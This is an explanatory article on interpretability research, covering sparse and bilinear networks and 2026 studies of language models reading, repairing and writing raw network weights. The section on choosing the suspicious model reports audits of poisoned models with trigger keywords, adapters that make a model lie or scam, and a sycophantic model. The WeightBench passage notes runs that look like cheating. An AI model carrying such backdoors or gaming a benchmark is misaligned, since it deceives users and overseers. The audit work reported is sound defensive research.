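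The follow-up work has not solved the problem of scale. The version of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* presented at the ICML conference in 2026 still describes scaling interpretable models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim leave larger sparse models to future work. A post about the method, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes the expense as "a terrible cost" but worth accepting because the resulting circuits are so clean.

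### Connecting sparse models to dense ones

If large sparse models need too much compute, a small one might still help to explain an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" between them before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge converts activations from one model into activations for the other. Training favours combinations that predict code well when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

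They tested this on a dense model with four layers. In the sparse model, they found a channel that represents the type of quotation mark and changed its value from double to single. They then translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit made the dense model treat a line beginning with "return" more like one beginning with "while", but the effect was weaker.

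This shows that the dense model uses information corresponding to the sparse channel, but not that the two models compute it in the same way. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for interpretability research, describes a more direct possibility. If researchers could identify the interference weights in a dense model, they might be able to remove them and recover a sparse model.

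Computations in dense models may also involve fewer neurons than people assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that MLP neurons in language models are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, and they use these neurons to trace circuits. Showing that a computation needs few neurons does not by itself make the weights between them readable.

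### Layers that linear algebra can analyse

Another way to get more readable weights is to change the nonlinearity. A bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) explains that we can express this computation with linear operations on a three-dimensional table of weights. This is impossible for a ReLU layer.

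For any one output, the table reduces to a symmetric matrix Q, and the output is xᵀQx. An eigendecomposition rewrites this as

λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

Each eigenvector e is an input direction, and its eigenvalue λ is the strength and sign of that direction's effect. If only a few eigenvalues are far from zero, a few directions explain the output.

A single bilinear neuron can compute exclusive-or if both of its weighted sums are x₁ − x₂. Its output is then (x₁ − x₂)², which is 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four input pairs. The matrix Q has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the eigenvector for 2 points along (1, −1), which shows that the output depends only on the difference between the two inputs.

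We could also compute the same function with three neurons, as x₁² + x₂² − 2x₁x₂. The weights look quite different, but Q is the same. The eigendecomposition is therefore unaffected by differences between weights that do not change the function, whereas a person reading the weights directly would have to recognise that the two versions are equivalent.

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) found that bilinear layers had interpretable structure with few important directions in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. They also report that bilinear layers perform competitively with standard ones. Bilinear layers therefore seem to reduce capability much less than sparse weights do.

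The method still requires an output with a known meaning, and the outputs of middle layers usually don't have one. It is also harder to use across several layers, because each layer multiplies pairs of its inputs. Two layers in a row therefore multiply four of the original inputs together, and a single matrix cannot describe the result.

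## Language models that read other networks' raw weights

In the research so far, people read the weights, usually with the help of code that ran the network or changed parts of it. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) instead had GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, read them. They report that Astra can tell from a list of raw weights what a small network does, repair a faulty network, and write a working one from scratch. They call this weight-space programming. The language model reasons about what each part of a network computes, or should compute, and sets the weights accordingly, without gradient descent.

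The team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published these results in a blog post on 2 November 2026, and other researchers began testing them within days. One early objection was that the post mixes different kinds of experiment. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that Astra worked from raw weights alone in some experiments but wrote Python programs in others. The table shows what Astra could use in six of them.

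| Task | Size of network | Python | Runs of the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,253 | No | No | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | No | No | 3 of 3 |
| Name a text model's language and find its copying heads | 7.2 million | Yes | No | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a controller for a simulated car | 172,000 | No | No | Success from 0% to 100% |
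| Write a network that plays Breakout | 20,486 | No | No | 517 points |
| Improve a language model at maths | 800 million | Yes | Up to 50 rounds | Score from 7.9% to 48.1% |

Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that some of the results cover thousands of trials, while others rest on three or four correct answers. He also credits the team with releasing complete logs of every experiment.

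### Naming a game from its first layer

The four game networks play Pong, Pac-Man, Breakout and Freeway on a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell has five inputs, for things such as the player's position, moving objects and obstacles. Goedecke (2026) points out in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that the prompt told Astra what each input stands for.

The grid has 500 inputs and the first layer has 32 neurons, so 16,000 of the network's 17,253 parameters are weights on labelled inputs. The researchers who studied InceptionV1 had to find labels for both ends of most weights themselves.

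After training, the first-layer weights also show where things appear in the game. Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so if that input is always zero, the weight keeps its small starting value. In Breakout the paddle moves only along the bottom row, so the weights for the player's position grow only there. Goedecke used three lines of Python to calculate the overall size of the 32 weights leaving each input and displayed the sizes as a heatmap, where the paddle's row and the Pac-Man maze are easy to recognise. He thinks a good human researcher could do everything Astra did in the post, although he finds it neat that Astra could do this calculation without running code.

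In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute in London. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models did no better than chance. Shuffling keeps every value but destroys the map each matrix computes, so the models had been using the positions of the weights.

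Much smaller models can do some of this. Willison (2026), *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, describes a model running on a laptop that also identifies a game from a network's weights. Goworek and colleagues found the same model less reliable over many runs. It named the right game in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 when they shuffled the weights.

They also trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment:

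- In Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally does nothing.
- In the second game, an asteroid has to fall onto a spaceship while dodging its bullets.
- In the third, a shooter stays on the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire at targets above and below.

In all three runs, Astra recovered the layout of Whac-A-Mole's nine holes and named the game. An earlier network with less training used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six.

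Astra mostly failed to identify how the games work. It described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it, and it never identified the spaceship as the source of the bullets. It called the asteroid game Frogger in all three runs, although its description of the layout was almost exact. The exception was one run on the shooter, in which Astra identified that the player never leaves the middle row even though "up" and "down" have strong weights, and inferred with 64% confidence that these actions fire at something. That run combined the map with the weights for the actions, which is a step towards explaining the network, but the other two runs described the targets as things to catch.

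### An audit without labels

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave a model less help. Ahmed trained small image classifiers, each with about 125,000 weights, rounded all the weights to three decimal places and pasted them into a prompt for Claude Opus 5.5. In the prompt, Ahmed described the layers and identified the red, green and blue input channels, but did not say what the outputs stood for. Claude had no tools and could not run the networks.

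Most of Claude's arithmetic on the weights was correct. Claude worked out that one network had stopped training after three updates from the network's running variances, which are used to normalise its activations. PyTorch, the software that trained the network, starts each running variance at 1. At every update it keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of the variance in the new batch. If a channel's activations hardly vary, its running variance after three updates is about 0.9³ = 0.729, and Claude found values close to this.

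Claude also worked out that one collection of images was grey, even though the prompt described them as colour images. If the three colour channels always carry the same picture, training changes their weights by the same amounts, so the weights can differ only by as much as their random starting values did. For a neuron with 27 inputs, PyTorch picks starting values between −0.192 and 0.192, so two can differ by at most 0.385. The largest differences in the two networks trained on these images were 0.367 and 0.345.

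The conclusion was right, but the evidence was weaker than it looked, because two networks trained on colour photographs of fast food also stayed below the limit. Claude then mistook the grey images, which showed Japanese characters, for MNIST's handwritten digits.

### Right groups, wrong names

Ahmed's most informative test used CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. In the standard order, the vehicles are outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9. Claude named the dataset with 90% confidence, partly because many output weights separate these four outputs from the other six. In another run with a reworded question, it also named all ten classes correctly.

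Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were 2, 4, 5 and 7. Renumbering does not affect how the network processes images, and its accuracy stayed at 82.4%. Claude found the group of four at its new positions, so it was reading the weights. But it concluded that the groups matched the standard order, and it gave the wrong names to all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. For the vehicles, it relied on the names in the last column.

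| Output | Class after renumbering | Class in the standard order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Airplane | Bird |
| 4 | Automobile | Deer |
| 5 | Ship | Dog |
| 7 | Truck | Horse |

Claude inferred the grouping from the weights but took the names from what it remembered about CIFAR-10. It had already explained in its answer about the original network that the weights show which outputs belong together, but that telling a cat from a dog relies on the usual order of the classes.

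Claude made a similar mistake with a network that classified satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy. The network had six outputs, including trees, buildings and roads. Claude described the images as animal photographs, with 70% confidence. It correctly found that a feature responding to green favours output 4, but it labelled that output "frog". Output 4 is the class for trees, which the feature responds to most strongly. Claude also found a strong connection between the outputs for buildings and roads, but labelled them "cat" and "dog".

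In both cases Claude had read some of the weights correctly but misinterpreted them. It also misread features deeper in the network. It labelled one feature "blue", although bluer images tend to activate it less. For a network that tells cats from dogs, Claude sampled 10 of the 78 neurons in the last hidden layer and concluded that the evidence was strongest at the top of the image. The evidence across all 78 neurons is strongest in the second of four rows.

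Ahmed tested only one model and ran most of these tests only once, including the one with renumbered outputs. The prompt for that test also invited Claude to name a well-known dataset, which may have encouraged it to rely on memory. Another model, or the same one on another attempt, might have considered that the order of the outputs had changed.

Claude's lack of tools also matters. The most conventional of Ahmed's networks performs about 2.9 million multiplications to process one image. Claude could write at most 128,000 tokens, so it could not have worked through even one image in writing. It reported that it had read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the ones between. Ahmed says that the results show what Claude did under these conditions and do not refute the findings of Takehi and colleagues.

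### Choosing the suspicious model

An auditor may want to check a model for a hidden fault without running it. Takehi and colleagues tested a version of this task on two language models, one of which was sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with users whether or not they were right. Astra could not identify the sycophantic model from the weights alone, but succeeded when it could inspect the models' attention patterns, which are activations.

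Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two language models, each with 190 million parameters, as text files and told it that one was poisoned. The poisoned model would write gibberish whenever it saw a certain keyword. Astra had no code to help it. When the poison was present throughout training, Astra identified the poisoned model in all 10 runs. When the researchers added the poison at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time.

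Astra never found the keyword in its 10 runs on the model poisoned throughout training, and it gave the same wrong explanation each time. It noticed that a few rare tokens had trained starting vectors in one model and untrained ones in the other, and concluded that these tokens were the trigger. But the gibberish in the training data contained random tokens from the whole vocabulary, so training on it had probably changed the rare tokens' vectors.

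The researchers also tested adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. Some made the model lie or try to scam people, and others gave it a harmless personality. Astra identified the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 attempts, a result that guessing would match or beat only about 1% of the time. It could not describe what the adapter did, and it did no better than chance on adapters with a hidden trigger.

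An audit like this can show which of two models to examine first, as long as the auditor knows that one of them is faulty and does not rely on the explanation given for the choice.

### Calculating an output from the weights

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to follow another network's computation from its weights. They gave a three-billion-parameter model the weights of tiny transformers, each with one layer and about 2,000 parameters. The weights entered as vectors instead of text, each tagged with the matrix it came from. The language model had to predict which of ten classes the tiny transformer would choose for a given input. New transformers kept arriving during training, so memorising particular weights would not help.

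Kabra and colleagues began with single multiplications of a matrix and a vector. The reader's accuracy stayed at about 10%, the level of guessing, for around 2,000 training steps, then jumped to about 92%, a delay similar to that of the network that learned modular addition. The reader never learned the task when it was trained without the tags.

The next task was to simulate a whole MLP block in one go, and here the reader got stuck at 45%. The block adds its result to its input:

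output = h + MLP(h)

A classifier that used only h and ignored the MLP's weights would have scored 45.1%. The reader had learned this shortcut rather than how to use the weight matrices.

Kabra and colleagues then split the simulation of a complete transformer into five steps, one for each stage of matrix multiplication. The reader did the multiplications, and ordinary code applied the nonlinearities and passed the results to the next step. This arrangement reached 99.0% accuracy on unseen transformers.

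The reader could therefore use the weights, but could not chain several operations together on its own. It was a small model with special training, so the limit may be different for Astra or Claude. Simulating a network also only predicts its output, so the 99% result does not explain why a transformer scores one class above another.

### Ending a model's loops

In the most widely reported experiment, Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model with about 800 million parameters that tends to get stuck repeating itself when it reasons about a problem. On MATH-500, a test of 500 maths problems, 93% of Qwen's answers reached the 32,768-token limit. Astra changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total, and Qwen's score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

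Astra had code, time and feedback, much like a human researcher. It could analyse Qwen in Python and run it on practice problems for up to 50 rounds, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report. Astra found that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 were writing a direction associated with the repetition, and weakened that direction. The Russian business magazine Инк says the successful session took about 20.3 hours.

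After the edit, only 33.1% of answers hit the limit. The share of answers that finished rose by about 60 percentage points, and the score rose by about 40. Getting about two thirds of the extra finished answers right would account for this gain without Qwen learning any new maths. The edit also raised the model's score on a test of following instructions from 21.0% to 62.3%, as we would expect if loops had been spoiling those answers too. Goworek and colleagues cite an analysis by Curtis Pyke, who found that the gain in maths shrinks sharply when Qwen chooses its tokens with different settings.

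The same approach failed on Gemma 3 270M, a smaller model from Google that rarely gets into loops. Its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at most. Takehi and colleagues conclude that editing weights can remove an obstacle to an ability a model already has, but may not give it a new ability.

The repair of the car controller is harder to interpret. The car had never got over a strip on the ground, but after the edit it backed up and jumped over the strip. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), which applies the idea to a real tractor, describes the repair as a single reply that changed 3.5% of the weights. A repair can work by adding a mechanism that overrides the old one where the old one fails. Making that kind of repair requires understanding the fault but not the rest of the network.

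*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) measures reading and repairing separately. It has 42 tasks on networks with 2,000 to 7 billion parameters. The language models can analyse weights in Python, but software blocks gradient descent and counts every run of the network. Scores range from 0 to 1, with deductions for damage to a network's other abilities.

| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
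|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Repairing networks | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Writing networks | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Compressing networks without data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The two repair scores are not quite comparable, because GPT-6.1-sol skipped four of the 13 repair tasks. All the scores may also be slightly too low, since runs that look like cheating get zero until a person reviews them, and nobody had done so yet. Even so, both models read weights much better than they repaired networks, and no model came close to repairing a language model as well as gradient-based methods can.

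In the tasks with impossible edits, the language model has to decide whether an ability is blocked or missing, which is the distinction between Qwen and Gemma. Three Claude models scored about 0.5, roughly what guessing would give. A model that cannot tell these cases apart will try both repairs, and only testing the edited network will show which one worked.

### Explaining networks that a model wrote

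The clearest explanations in this line of work are of networks that language models wrote. Astra, given the rules and source code of Breakout, wrote a network to play it in a single reply. In the original experiment, the network scored 517 points, compared with 25 for a network of the same shape after long training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Goworek and colleagues got 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts. They point out that well-tuned PPO can score far higher, around 679, though that setup may differ from this one.

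Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's original network are nonzero. Six of the 32 neurons in the first layer do anything. Two track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land. The second layer then moves the paddle towards that column.

Goworek and colleagues gave one of Astra's Breakout networks to Claude Opus 5.5 and, in a separate session, to Astra, and asked each to translate it into an ordinary Python program. The researchers let the models analyse the weights with code but told them not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested, and the models' descriptions of the neurons matched Astra's original design. Both models also found that the network ignores the bricks. Together, the programs and descriptions explain the network in the full sense, because they give each part a role and predict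 what the network will do.

But these networks are unusually easy to explain because Astra designed a strategy first and then chose each weight to carry it out. Many of the weights have values in the hundreds, which makes the neurons act as on/off switches. A network trained by PPO uses nearly all its weights, and their typical size is 0.08. Nobody has shown that a language model can translate such a network into a short program. Gao and colleagues made weights more readable in a different way, by training with most of them at zero.

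This works only if someone can state the strategy. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra, without showing it any images, to write a network that recognises handwritten digits.

| Method | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Network written by Astra, average of three | 49.6% |
| Comparing each image with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Training a network of the same shape | 96.7% |

Astra used detectors for strokes and loops. Guessing would have been right only about 10% of the time, so its general information about digits helped. But the readable version lacked most of what a trained network learns about handwriting.

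### A new ability or a familiar method?

Neel Nanda, first author of the modular addition study, called Astra "surprisingly capable of doing old school mechanistic interpretability research". Goworek and colleagues cite this remark and broadly agree. They note that Astra found the copying heads in small text models by multiplying weight matrices, a method that Elhage and colleagues had published and that nobody had mentioned to Astra.

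Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, gives a similar explanation in the Hindustan Times. He thinks Astra probably acquired these abilities because its training included earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. Goworek and colleagues suspect that training on coding tasks also helped. The models they tested could write a good game strategy as Python code about one model generation before they could write it as weights. A Breakout program by Claude Opus 5 scored 580 points, but the networks whose weights it wrote scored about 31.

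If Barez is right, language models may do best where people have already worked out what to look for. They could still save researchers a lot of time, because sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition produce far more parts than anyone can inspect by hand. The models that Astra repaired are thousands of times smaller than Astra.
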